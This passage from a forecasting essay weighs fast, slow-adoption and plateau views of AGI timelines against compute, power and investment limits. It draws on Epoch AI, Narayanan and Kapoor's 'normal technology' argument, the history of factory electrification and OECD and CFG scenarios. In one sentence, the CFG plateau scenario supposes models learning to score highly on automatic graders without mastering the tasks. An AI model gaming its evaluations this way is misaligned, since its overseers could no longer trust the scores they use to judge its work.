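In a recorded conversation in 2025, Sevilla and Edelman of the research group Epoch AI extended existing trends and arrived at less extreme dates. They described what they thought would most likely happen if nobody intervened.

| Year | AI's abilities | Economy |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | Writes most or all code and has solved a famous problem in mathematics or physics | Growth of perhaps 4% a year, against about 2% now |
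| 2035 | Does every cognitive task as cheaply as a person | Growth of about 10% a year |
| 2040 | Can replace nearly all human labour, including physical work | Too uncertain to forecast |

At least one part of this forecast was too slow. One forecaster said it would not be very surprising if AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, within five years. AI proved it in November 2026.

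Their dates are later than the AI Futures Project's mainly because they expect AI to speed up AI research only weakly. They think better algorithms come from running large experiments, so even an enormous number of AIs doing research would be short of chips to test their ideas. One of them said that if this turned out to be wrong, the ending of *AI 2027* would look basically right.

Physical work adds another delay. By their estimate, only about 30% of working time in the United States goes on tasks people could do remotely. Automating those tasks might raise growth to 10% a year, but much faster growth would need robots. At $100,000 each, a workforce of 100 million robots would cost $10 trillion. In their scenario, mass production begins around 2035 and takes about three years to produce hundreds of millions of robots or more.

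They were less confident than they appear in the table. One gave a 90% range of 2027 to 2045 or 2050 for the automation of all cognitive work. The other thought 2034 the most likely year but put the median perhaps a decade later, because more things could delay progress than speed it up. A median in the mid-2040s is close to the gradual view.

### What is left of 2035 to 2060

If the fast view is right, the schedule's last two stages will be over at about the time they were due to begin. In one ending of *AI 2027*, people start colonising space around 2030, when firms in the schedule are only beginning to adopt general-purpose systems widely.

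That also requires very quick integration. Sevilla and Edelman expect new abilities to come into use within a year or two, perhaps within months, because they will appear inside products people already have and AI will help to set them up. But early AGI does not guarantee quick integration. Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, suspects that many people who expect AGI very soon also expect it to take a long time to transform the world. Cotra suggests asking them to imagine that in 2028 AI takes over all the intellectual work of scientists and engineers in fields such as batteries and spacecraft. How many years of progress at the old pace would each calendar year then bring? If the answer is three, the 25 years from 2035 to 2060 would bring 75 years of technological progress, and if it is 100, any decade-by-decade forecast would be pointless.

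Sevilla and Edelman say their own forecasting fails by about 2040. They tried to guess how long it would then take to capture the sun's entire energy output, which is about 100 trillion times what humanity uses. One suggested five years or less, while the other thought growth might stall again and it could take at least 2,000 years. For the years up to 2038, they had argued about many details, such as how much robots would slow things down, but their rough dates were similar.

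The fast view therefore offers no detailed alternative to the schedule for 2040 to 2060. But if AGI has not arrived by the early 2030s, Todd's argument implies that growth in investment and research will also have slowed. The schedule's later dates would then look more plausible than they do now.

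## The slow-adoption view: capable AI that takes decades to spread

People who hold the slow-adoption view think that firms and public services have to reorganise around AI, and that better models do little to speed this up. They can therefore accept almost everything the fast forecasters say about how quickly AI is improving.

The best-known statement of this view is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies because both changed societies profoundly, but over decades. They present slow change as the median outcome, put no probabilities on it and exclude military AI.

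### From a method to reorganised work

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from laboratory to economy into four stages. Narayanan's slides, *AI as Normal Technology*, illustrate them with programming. The first stage produces a method, in this case the large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. The second turns the method into a product, a code editor that contains a model. In the third, early adoption, individuals use the editor to make simple apps. In the fourth, adaptation, people and institutions change how they work. Narayanan's example of this last stage is "extreme personalization", presumably software that fits one user's needs.

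Turning a method into a product is slow when mistakes can cause serious harm. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, became better at chess than any human after a few hours of playing against itself, because losing a practice game harms no one. Self-driving cars also improve with practice, since a better car can drive in harder conditions and collect better data. But this process has taken over two decades, because developers could expand each round of driving only as far as safety allowed.

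Testing can also miss faults that appear in use. A sepsis prediction tool from the software company Epic looked accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it had partly relied on doctors who had already spotted the problem. Regulators therefore have good reason to demand evidence before hospitals depend on such tools, and collecting that evidence takes time. Narayanan and Kapoor reviewed about 50 uses of prediction in decisions about individuals, such as judging whether a defendant will reoffend, and found that most still relied on decades-old statistical techniques.

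Liability slows early use in the same fields. A doctor who follows a chatbot's wrong diagnosis can still face a malpractice claim, so using AI to transcribe notes or give a second opinion is safer than letting it decide. Even where little is at stake, people need time to learn what a new tool is good for. Almost a year after "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, appeared in ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users used them on any given day.

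Much of the knowledge in an organisation is tacit, meaning that nobody has written it down. An experienced claims handler at an insurance company may know which garages inflate their bills, but no manual lists them. AI has to learn such knowledge in each industry and sometimes in each firm. Privacy rules and firms' reluctance to share data stop what it learns at one company from being used at the next.

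Adaptation is the least predictable stage because it often needs many parties to change together. American air traffic control still runs on technology from the middle of the last century, although the harm from the delay is well known. Narayanan and Kapoor also find that AI tends to speed up work that earlier software had already made fast, while the real bottleneck remains. If a building permit takes a year, including two weeks to prepare the documents, AI that prepares them instantly shortens the process by about 4%.

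### How American factories electrified

The history of electric power is the main evidence that these delays can add up to decades. Devine (1983) reconstructed it in *From Shafts to Wires* from firsthand accounts by engineers and factory owners.

In a steam-powered factory, a single engine turned metal shafts that hung from the ceiling, and leather belts carried the motion down to the machines. All the shafts turned all day, even when few machines were in use. The machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, and one breakdown could stop a room or the whole factory.

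Electric motors probably first drove factory machinery in 1883, a year after Thomas Edison began selling electric power. At first owners replaced the steam engine with a large motor and kept the shafts and belts. In some textile mills one motor drove more than a thousand looms. During the 1890s some factories began to give each group of machines its own motor and a shorter shaft. This "group drive" let owners switch off departments that had no work and typically cut coal use by 20% to 25%. But fuel for power made up at most about 3% of production costs, so the saving lowered total costs by less than 1%.

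The large gains came from "unit drive", in which every machine had its own motor. Owners could arrange machines in the order of the work instead of around the shafts, so materials travelled shorter distances. Without overhead shafts, cranes could carry heavy parts anywhere in the building, and there was room for better lighting. When a motor failed, only one machine stopped. In 1901 Professor F. B. Crocker of Columbia University told engineers that factories using electric drive often produced 20% to 30% more with the same floor space, machinery and workers.

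Yet unit drive became the usual method only in the 1920s. Most owners still had steam-era factories in good working order, and David and Wright (1999) argue in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* that replacing them did not pay. Toolmakers also had to redesign their products, and in 1904 several of the largest lathe manufacturers had adapted only 30% of their range to individual motors. Cheap electricity was also slow to arrive. In 1909, factories still generated the power for 64% of their motor capacity, and utilities became the main supplier only during the following decade.

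For about thirty years, output in American manufacturing grew less than 1% a year faster than the capital and labour used to produce it. Between 1919 and 1929 the gap rose to more than 5% a year. Growth sped up in thirteen of the fourteen main industry groups, which suggests a general cause. The surge began 36 years after the first electric motor was used in a factory, and 20 years after 1899, when motors still supplied less than 5% of the power driving factory machinery. Where the lag falls within the familiar range of "two to four decades" depends on which date is taken as the start.

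The technology explains only part of the surge. Mass immigration from Europe ended after 1914, and by the 1920s industrial wages were 50% to 70% higher, relative to prices, than a decade earlier, which gave employers a strong new reason to get more from each worker. Schooling also mattered, because the new factories needed people who could learn a succession of routines, and American high schools were producing them. British factories were about as fully electrified as American ones by the late 1930s but gained much less in productivity, and David and Wright suggest that weaker education and training were part of the reason.

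In *Can General Purpose Technology Theory Explain Economic Growth?*, Ristuccia and Solomou compared the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Japan and found no general productivity bonus from electrification. Their finding weakens any claim that a general-purpose technology must eventually produce a surge like the American one, but it does not make quick reorganisation more likely.

### The same lag applied to AI

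The years below follow if general-purpose AI entered ordinary business in 2025 and then spreads exactly as fast as electric motors did. The first comparison matches 2025 to 1883, when a factory first used a motor, and the second matches it to 1899, when motors had a small but established place.

| Electric motors' share of factory drive power | Actual year | If 2025 is like 1883 | If 2025 is like 1899 |
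|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5% | 1899 | 2041 | 2025 |
| About 25% | 1909 | 2051 | 2035 |
| 53%, and the productivity surge begins | 1919 | 2061 | 2045 |
| 78% | 1929 | 2071 | 2055 |

On either comparison, the staged forecast is too optimistic about the 2030s. It predicts that most industries will routinely use general-purpose systems by 2040, but the share would be under 5% on the slower comparison and roughly 40% on the faster one. The forecast's later stages fit the lag much better, since use would still be spreading to slower sectors between 2040 and 2060, and the main economic gains would begin then or just after.

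The 2040 date could still be right under a weaker reading of "routine use". Motors provided more than half of factory power in 1919, but many were still turning shafts. Similarly, nearly every insurance company could have AI at every desk by 2040 and still process claims through the same departments in the same order. The schedule would then be right about use, but the large gains in output would not yet have arrived.

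The table deserves little weight as a forecast. In 1999, David and Wright warned against assuming that computers would follow the dynamo's path, because a new technology's path depends on decisions nobody has made yet. Latecomers can also move faster than pioneers. Britain set up its Central Electricity Board only in 1926, built most of its national grid between 1929 and 1933, and matched the American level of factory electrification by the end of the 1930s. A firm that adopts AI in 2035 could likewise copy what others spent ten years working out. Firms also don't have to wait for a utility to reach their district, as many small manufacturers did with electricity. The column that starts from 1883 is therefore probably too slow.

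Narayanan and Kapoor offer no such dates. When the *AI 2027* team asked them what the world would look like in 2027, they answered that it would be much like 2025. They decline to describe 2035 or 2045 because they think political and institutional choices could still lead to very different futures.

### Whether software escapes the lag

The main objection to comparing AI with electricity is that factories had to wait for motors, wiring and new buildings, while an AI company can release a model to hundreds of millions of people overnight. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, reply that "deployment is not diffusion", because people may have access to a tool and hardly use it. They accept that instant release removes one delay, and think it has probably made diffusion slightly faster.

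Part of their evidence is out of date. They pointed out that ChatGPT's growth slowed sharply after its first two months and that it apparently had only 200 million users a year later, but use of the leading systems has since grown well beyond that.

The stronger version of the objection is that AI, unlike an electric motor, can help install itself. A capable system could read a company's records, write the software that connects its databases and propose new job descriptions. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that many of the limits lie outside the AI, so it cannot remove them by improving its own design. A better model does not change who is liable when a patient dies, or make it possible to learn in a week whether a drug is safe over five years. They concede that they are more likely to be wrong if AI becomes able to improve itself repeatedly. In September 2025 they thought the field was nowhere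 near that point, but they made that judgement before the evidence of faster AI research that led the fast forecasters to revise their forecasts in November 2026.

Tacit knowledge may be a weaker barrier than proponents of the slow-adoption view suppose. theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, proposes paying people to let a company record them at work and then training the next model on the recordings. AI could also manage other AIs. Recordings would not capture everything, and some clients and regulators would forbid them. But if AI can learn a whole job this way, a firm that adopts it will have far fewer staff to retrain, shortening one of the slowest parts of adaptation.

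An industry can also change without its existing firms reorganising. Electric utilities found it hard to sell to manufacturers that already had their own generators, and much easier to sell to those building new plants. An insurer founded in 2030 could design every process around AI and take customers from older companies that never adapt. The slow-adoption view is therefore strongest for hospitals, courts and aviation, where newcomers face the same rules as everyone else, and weakest for lightly regulated work such as advertising or software.

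Today's pace of adoption cannot show which side is right, because both can accept a slow start. *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (How to Think About Technology, 2026) describes people taking up generative AI "in the most normal way imaginable". *AI is not normal technology*, an essay from the other side, accepts that the effects may arrive gradually at first but argues that this does not make the technology normal.

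### Early AGI in a slow economy

The slow-adoption view does not depend on AI progress slowing. Narayanan and Kapoor say their argument holds even if progress in methods "can be arbitrarily sped up". They were puzzled when readers disappointed by OpenAI's GPT-5 took this as support for their view, since a poor model is no evidence of how fast organisations change. The forum post *Is "AI as Normal Technology" a misnomer?* cites an interview in which Narayanan seems to foresee chief executives deferring to AI on most of their big decisions, and many people would call such a system AGI.

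The view therefore fits any definition of AGI that only requires a working system to match people at most desk work, but not the AI Futures Project's "top-expert-dominating AI". Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained human teams with simple tools at forecasting elections or persuading people to act against their own interests. They also think AI should be compared with people who have AI to help them, a much harder standard to beat.

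They object to the concept of AGI as AI that can do all economically valuable work. When a machine takes over a task, the task becomes cheap, and people move to work that machines can't yet do. Much of that work may consist of telling AI what to do and checking the results. A truck driver today also inspects the vehicle, secures the load and deals with paperwork, so a truck that drives itself on the highway changes the job without ending it. AI could eventually do every task that was valuable in 2025 and still be unable to do some that are valuable in 2045. The expert panel avoids part of this problem by fixing its standard at 2025, but a system could meet that standard while people still had plenty of new work.

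Narayanan and Kapoor, in their newsletter *AI as Normal Technology*, also deny that any level of capability will bring sudden economic effects. They doubt that people will necessarily be able to tell, even afterwards, whether someone has built AGI. If they are right, the date of the first AGI prototype matters much less than the schedule implies. A prototype in 2032 would refute the schedule's capability forecast, but the schedule's industry dates could still be roughly right, or even too early.

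## The plateau view: present methods stop short of AGI

The plateau view is that today's AI methods will stop making progress before they produce AGI. The schedule already allows for this after 2040. But forecasters use "plateau" for several events, and evidence that one is coming may have little bearing on whether the others are.

### What "plateau" can mean

Strictly, a plateau means that AI's abilities stop improving. Some people also use the word when each gain costs far more than the last, or when investors stop funding gains that researchers could still make.

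| | 2030 | 2040 | 2060 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ability stops rising** | Bigger, costlier models have done no better than their predecessors for several years | AI is a routine tool, and new versions are cheaper but no more capable | No AGI, unless someone has found a new method |
| **Each gain costs far more** | New models are better, but only two or three companies can afford to train one | A clearly better model appears every five to ten years | AGI is possible if chips have become cheap enough |
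| **Investment collapses** | Companies have cancelled large training runs, although small experiments still show gains | Funding has probably returned and progress has resumed | The collapse has cost perhaps a decade, and AGI may exist |

Rising costs can slow AI progress in a way that looks much like a ceiling on present methods. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, estimates that more compute and better algorithms together have multiplied the effective scale of AI training 12 to 15 times a year. If each equal step in ability needs ten times the effective scale, a step takes less than a year at that pace. If growth fell to 1.5 times a year, the same step would take nearly six years, even though the methods would work as well as before.

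An investment collapse would not stop progress completely either. CFG attributes roughly a threefold gain per year to algorithms alone, though those gains may partly depend on a growing supply of chips for experiments. Yann LeCun, probably the best-known critic of current methods, warned in June 2026 that AI companies face a "big bubble explosion" unless they raise prices (Constantin 2026, *Yann LeCun calls xAI a 'failure', warns of AI bubble*). If he is right, many training runs will be delayed, but a crash would not show that his criticism of current methods is correct.

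### The technical case and the evidence of 2026

LeCun argues that language models will never reach real intelligence. He developed the convolutional neural network, which phone cameras and medical scanners still use, and spent 12 years as chief AI scientist at Meta. He left to build "world models", systems that learn how the physical world behaves and predict what an action would do. His new company has raised a reported $1 billion (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*), so he has money as well as reputation at stake in this argument.

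LeCun's favourite illustration is a calculation that appears in IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026). A large language model trains on 20 to 30 trillion tokens, each roughly a word. At three bytes per token, that is 60 to 90 terabytes, nearly all the public text on the internet. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerve carries about 2 megabytes a second, for a total of about 115 terabytes. He rounds both totals to 100 terabytes and concludes that training on text alone will never produce human-level AI.

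The comparison is weaker than it looks because it counts raw bytes, and most of what reaches a child's eyes repeats what they saw a moment earlier. Children who are blind from birth receive almost none of this data and still grow up to be lawyers and programmers. But they learn by touching things and moving around, so LeCun could reply that contact with the world matters more than sight. His conclusion also applies only to learning from text, while leading models now also learn from images and from trial and error.

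LeCun has better evidence in what machines still can't do. In Seoul in October 2026, he accepted that language models excel at programming and mathematics, where sequences are predictable, but said that most of the real world is much harder to predict. His examples, reported in IT之家's *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026), are that nobody has built a car that drives itself anywhere in any conditions, though a teenager can learn to drive with a few hours' practice, and that no robot can do a job without training for it.

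These failures count heavily against early HLMI but less against AGI, which covers only desk work. Tax accountancy doesn't require physical skill, so the objection applies to it only if abstract reasoning depends on physical intuition. Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind argues something close to this, according to IT之家. He thinks AI should gain physical intuition in simulated environments before it derives formulas or writes code. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis makes that hard to believe, at least for pure mathematics.

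Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of language models, called the proof "truly, genuinely amazing" but doubts that the method will work elsewhere. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, Marcus (2026) points out that Alpöge, an exceptional mathematician, guided Anthropic's Claude for months. They also had Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, and mathlib, a library of more than two million lines of formal mathematics. Medicine and business have no equivalent of Lean or mathlib. Marcus compares the result to the chess computer Deep Blue, which beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 but had few other uses.

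Human guidance explains less of OpenAI's October results, when it published solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems. The next day, Marcus (2026), in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop*, complained that the company had disclosed neither its procedure nor its failure rate. He wrote that the system could be a real step towards AGI or a clever use of checkable problems "with no generality whatsoever". Mowshowitz has since reported that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. The model therefore solved or made progress on about 9% of them, which is a low success rate, but it did so with little human guidance.

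The comparison with Deep Blue is also poor, because Deep Blue could only play chess, while people use Claude for contracts and computer code, among other things. Mertens and colleagues found rising success on ordinary text-based tasks that human workers had to grade. But Marcus's point about checkable answers remains the most serious objection. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, an OECD working paper (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), also reports that gains from training on problems with checkable answers seem to spread less widely than gains from training on general text.

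Long tasks may be difficult for the same reason. METR measured an 80% success rate on three-hour programming tasks, which is clear progress, but one failure in five is too many for unsupervised work, and Marcus still considers AI too untrustworthy for many applications. Lean can reject a false step in a long proof before anything else depends on it, but a business negotiation has no such check, so the first sign of a mistake may be a lost customer.

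Current models also learn little once their training ends. An employee who discovers in March that a supplier always delivers late will remember it in June. A model has to find that fact in its notes or in text a user supplies, because its parameters, the numbers that encode what it has learned, no longer change. Hobbs and colleagues think that better notes and longer inputs might gradually come close to real learning, or that memory might remain a bottleneck. But Patel accepts this objection and still gives an early date for superintelligence, so accepting it does not require expecting a plateau.

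### The OECD's four scenarios

Hobbs and colleagues consider four outcomes plausible for 2030.

| Scenario | What AI can do in 2030 | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Many tasks that take a person hours, but unreliably | Write detailed prompts, supply context and review the results |
| Progress slows | Well-defined tasks that take hours or days | Define the tasks and check important decisions |
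| Progress continues | Many professional tasks on a computer that take a month | Set goals and limits |
| Progress accelerates | Cognitive work at or above human level | Work with AI where necessary |

The paper builds its scenarios from published research, expert interviews and foresight methods such as trend analysis. It extends past trends to make each scenario more concrete, and describes AI's abilities on nine scales, from language to robotics, on which 5 is human level. The best systems of late 2024 scored 2 or 3 on every scale. The paper uses information up to October 2025. It gives no probabilities, and the experts had little confidence in their ability to predict the pace of progress.

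In the stall scenario, existing methods reach fundamental limits after 2025, and nobody finds an innovation as important as the transformer, the design behind today's language models. One possible reason is that models mostly memorise and fill in the gaps between examples, so their vast knowledge hides weak reasoning. If so, their performance would be limited on problems unlike their training data, and training on problems with checkable answers might raise that limit only in mathematics and code. Disappointing gains could also discourage investors from funding larger training runs. Firms would still keep finding uses for the models they already had.

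Hobbs and colleagues also cite studies that found genuine abstraction inside models, so the memorisation theory was already in dispute. It has since become harder to defend, because no proof of the Riemann hypothesis existed for Claude to memorise. Only the year before, AI had reached gold-medal level in a competition for school students, so progress has not stalled at the level of 2025. It could still stall, but at a higher level than the one in the paper.

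In the restated first stage of the schedule, AI does not do dependable unsupervised work across most occupations before 2030. That forecast would hold if progress stalled, and probably also if it slowed. If progress continues at the recent pace, AI would handle month-long tasks with little direction, which would come close to refuting the forecast.

### A plateau by 2029

CFG's *The future of AI* describes a plateau scenario in which companies run out of high-quality text and synthetic data proves a costly and ineffective substitute. They turn to trial-and-error training, but each field needs its own automatic grader, and models learn to get high scores without mastering the tasks. An economic downturn makes investors cautious. By late 2026 progress has largely flattened, and in 2027 the leading company gambles on a training run with five times more compute than any public model has used.

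The scenario then has two endings. In one, the new model is only slightly better, AI shares collapse and a mild "AI winter" follows, though cheap, useful products keep spreading. In the other, the gamble succeeds, and within months a rival releases a similarly capable model that criminals adapt for hacking. The plateau in this second ending is over after about a year, which illustrates why no pause should be assumed to be permanent.

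Coding agents have become routine in software teams, as CFG imagined, but neither the flattening nor the investment shortage has happened when the scenario said it would. The scenario could still happen later. CFG wrote it to help governments prepare and doesn't say how likely it is.

The German appliedAI Institute's *Preparing for the Age of AI*, which the institute's experts last reviewed in August 2026, gives a plateau over the next 36 months a 5% chance. It gives progress at the recent pace 50% and faster progress 45%. In its plateau scenario, models would improve only marginally, mostly in cost, speed and reliability, and long unsupervised tasks would remain difficult.

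The Institute has no category for a moderate slowdown, so the OECD's "progress slows" scenario would fall partly under its plateau and partly under its "continued pace". That 5% is therefore not the chance that progress slows. The Institute also doesn't explain how it chose its numbers.

The estimate covers only the period to 2029, while the schedule puts a possible plateau decades later. If every three-year period had the same independent 5% chance of a plateau, the chance of at least one in the next 33 years would be about 43%. But most of those plateaus could be short, and a three-year pause in the 2030s would not prevent AGI by 2060.

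### Earlier AI winters

AI funding has had two long slumps, which researchers call winters. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill told Britain's research council that programs that solved toy problems failed on real ones because the number of possibilities grew too quickly. Britain cut most of its university AI research and didn't resume it on a large scale until about 1983. American military funding for AI also fell in the 1970s.

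The second slump began in 1987, when the market for specialised AI computers collapsed. Companies had bought expert systems, programs that followed large sets of hand-written rules, and found them expensive to maintain and useless when a case fell outside the rules. Funding stayed scarce well into the 1990s. Research continued, though, and Deep Blue beat Kasparov at chess only ten years after the crash.

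Some of the same causes are present now. AI still performs better on tests than in messy real work, and Marcus argues that profits do not justify the investment. But hundreds of millions of people already use today's systems every week, and many of their employers pay for them. Expert systems never had that many users. Another winter of about ten years would make most of the fast view's dates wrong, but it would not on its own delay AGI until 2060.

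### If AGI needs a new idea

For a plateau to last that long, AGI would probably have to depend on an idea nobody has had yet. LeCun thinks world models are the place to look, but they may turn out to lack something too. Forecasters can't predict when a new idea will arrive by extending a trend, as they can with test scores or computing power.

People who hold the plateau view can still roughly model their uncertainty by assuming, for example, a 2% chance each year from 2027 that someone finds the missing idea and turns it into AGI. The resulting overall chances are surprisingly close to those implied by the expert panel's medians.

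| By the end of | With a 2% chance each year | Expert panel, rough overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 23% | 20% |
| 2050 | 38% | 40% |
| 2065 | 55% | 60% |

Someone who knew nothing about how close the idea was, and thought it had a small chance of appearing each year, would give much the same answers as the panelists. The panelists probably did not reason this way, but the match shows that a mid-century forecast need not come from detailed knowledge of the steps to AGI.

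The date depends almost entirely on that yearly chance. At 2%, the odds become even in 2061, about when prototypes are due in the schedule. At 4%, they become even around the end of 2043, and at 1%, not until 2095. We can't determine from today's test scores which figure is right. People who hold the fast view would add that the chance won't stay constant, because AI will soon be searching for the idea too.

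If the yearly chance of AGI stays at 2% and 2040 begins without AGI, the date by which the chance of having it reaches 50% moves from 2061 to 2074. A forecaster who was unsure about the 2% should move the date later still, because thirteen years without AGI would suggest that the true yearly chance was lower.

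## Whether chips, power, money and policy allow growth after 2030

In the staged forecast, general-purpose systems become reliable in the 2030s partly because chips, electricity and money for AI keep growing. The competing views also depend on compute. On the fast view, AI needs chips to test its own research ideas. The gradual view draws support from surveys of AI researchers, who thought cheaper computation had mattered more to past progress than anything else. Hospitals that adopt AI slowly will still need chips to run it. One kind of plateau begins when nobody can pay for the next improvement.

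### How fast compute is growing

The compute used to train the largest language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). The supply of chips has grown much more slowly. The electricity figure in the table comes from Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a study for Google DeepMind.

| | Growth per year | Time to double |
|---|---|---|
| Compute in the largest training runs | 5 times | 5 months |
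| Cost of the largest training runs | 3.5 times | 7 months |
| Total compute of the AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5 times | 9 months |
| Electrical power for the largest training runs | 2.1 times | 11 months |
| Chip performance per dollar | 1.49 times | 20 months |

The amount of compute sold each year is growing for two reasons. The largest cloud companies have been raising their investment by about 70% a year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), and each dollar buys 49% more performance than it did a year earlier. Together these give the 2.5-fold annual growth in the table (1.7 × 1.49). If spending stopped rising, the compute sold would still grow, but only by about 50% a year.

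Training runs can't outgrow the chip supply for long. When Epoch AI made its projections for 2030, a leading run used about 2.5% of the world's AI chips. If that share doubles every year, a single run will need all of them after a little over five years. Runs are also getting longer, which accounts for about a third of the growth in training compute. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* explains that, at the current rate, runs will last a year by about 2029. Developers have little reason to train for much longer than that, because a rival who starts later with better chips and algorithms could finish first. So growth from using a larger share of the world's chips and from running longer will probably end around 2030, even if nothing goes wrong.

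Compute alone understates progress in running AI agents. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while compute grew 2.6 times. Running agents also depends on memory and on the links between chips, and both have improved.

### Which limit comes first

In 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* estimated the largest training run that each physical limit would allow by the end of the decade. For comparison, GPT-4 probably took about 2 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train.

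| Limit | Largest possible run, in operations |
|---|---|
| Power at a single site | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power from sites across the United States | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chip production | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Training data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Delays inside the training run | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

The last limit exists because training is a long sequence of steps, and no step can start until the one before it finishes. Beyond some point, adding chips no longer shortens training.

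Epoch AI concluded that a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ operations, 10,000 times as many as GPT-4's, would probably be possible by 2030. Power would be the first constraint and chips the second. Developers may run out of public human-written text before 2030, but images, video and AI-generated text could fill the gap. The more recent *AI in 2030* reaches a similar conclusion, with runs about 1,000 times larger than the leading ones when it was written. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a 125-fold increase by 2030, equal to three years of growth at the present rate.

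A training run on that scale would need about 10 gigawatts, which only the largest power plants produce. Epoch AI estimates that AI as a whole would use between 1.2% and 2.4% of the world's electricity in 2030, about as much as the International Energy Agency expects electric vehicles to use. The higher estimate looks too low, though. It assumes that AI used 10 terawatt-hours in 2023 and that this doubles every year, which gives 1,280 terawatt-hours in 2030, not the 640 in the published calculation. That would be nearly 5% of the world's electricity.

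The world could generate that much power, but developers need it soon and at particular sites. A gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build, while new power stations may have to be planned three to five years ahead. Splitting a training run between several sites reduces the power needed at each one, and developers have started to do this.

By 2026 the most pressing shortage was chips. SemiAnalysis' *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* reports that cloud companies would build more data centres if they could get enough advanced processors and memory. A major bottleneck is a single production process at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the best AI chips.

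Power could become the main constraint again. The most advanced chips require extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print circuits using light with very short wavelengths. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* estimates that if half of these machines' capacity went to AI, the chips produced between 2026 and 2031 could draw 390 to 430 gigawatts in total. It expects the actual figure to be 373 gigawatts. Running constantly, chips drawing that much power would use about 3,300 terawatt-hours a year, or an eighth of the electricity the world is likely to use in 2030.

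### Who pays

Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta expect to spend over $720 billion on capital projects in 2026, nearly three times as much as two years earlier, as Chang (2026) reports in *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny*. These four companies and Oracle have committed more than $3 trillion to leases, construction, energy and equipment, according to a Bloomberg count summarised by IT之家. Alphabet, Google's parent company, accounts for over $1 trillion of this, nearly eight times its total a year before. Some of the money is for things other than data centres, and some of Meta's leases last 30 years.

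Even very profitable companies are finding this hard to afford. Alphabet and Meta now have negative free cash flow: they spend more on operations and investment than they take in. Oracle's free cash flow turned negative earlier, and the company expects it to stay negative until 2028. In late October, worries about spending helped wipe $1 trillion off the Nasdaq 100, an index dominated by technology companies (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*).

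Lenders have become more cautious too. *AI: The $10 Trillion AI Build Meets Its Bankers* (Parekh, 2026) reports that companies issued $113 billion of AI-related debt in June 2026 but only $23 billion in September. Three months is too short to establish a trend, and Parekh expects the data centres to be built, but more slowly. But AI investment has already reached 3.6% of American GDP, against a peak of 2.2% for the railways. Still, *AI investment boom puts Big Tech’s free cash flow under pressure* (Murugaboopathy and Dogra, 2026) found in July that the cloud companies were starting to earn returns on their spending.

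The leading AI developers have been able to grow faster than the industry because they started with a small share of it. OpenAI and Anthropic together had perhaps 15% to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. Epoch AI calculates that if their compute quadruples every year while the world's triples, they will have about 80% within five years. After that, they can grow only as fast as the whole industry does.

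To quadruple its compute each year while chips improve at today's rate, the whole industry would have to increase its spending about 2.7-fold a year. Spending of $1 trillion in 2027 would become about $19 trillion in 2030, almost a fifth of the world's current annual output. Epoch AI thinks such growth would be feasible only if AI had begun to accelerate the economy dramatically. People who hold the fast view can expect that acceleration, but anyone who expects ordinary economic growth in the early 2030s should also expect compute growth to slow.

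Long construction times are another reason to expect slower growth. A company can rent a few hundred chips almost immediately, but a large data centre takes one to three years to build and a new chip factory takes four or five. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that every tenfold increase in a laboratory's compute adds about a year to the wait. Investors want to see what one round of building earns before they pay for the next, so a longer wait for one round delays the next. By this reasoning, a laboratory on course to own a trillion dollars' worth of compute in about 2030 would reach that level in about 2035 instead.

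The delay has not appeared so far. That calculation assumed OpenAI's compute would grow 2.2-fold a year, but the company planned to triple its compute spending to $50 billion in 2026.

### What a slowdown would do to the dates

As an illustration, suppose training compute grows fourfold a year from 2025 to 2030 and 1.4-fold a year from 2030 to 2040. The second rate is close to what would happen if AI budgets stopped growing and chips improved slightly more slowly than they do now.

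In the first five years, compute would grow about 1,000-fold (4⁵ = 1,024). In the next ten, it would grow about 29-fold (1.4¹⁰ ≈ 28.9), an increase that would take less than two and a half years at the earlier pace. If fourfold annual growth continued through the 2030s, compute would grow about a million-fold in that decade.

The effect on AGI depends on how fast algorithms improve. CFG estimates a roughly threefold gain each year. A forecaster who still sees no AGI in 2030 might think it could take up to twenty more tenfold increases in effective scale (compute multiplied by the efficiency of algorithms), with every point in that range equally likely. Her chance of AGI in each decade would then be as follows.

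| After 2030 | 2030s | 2040s | 2050s | After 2060 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute and algorithms keep their present pace | 54% | 46% | 0% | 0% |
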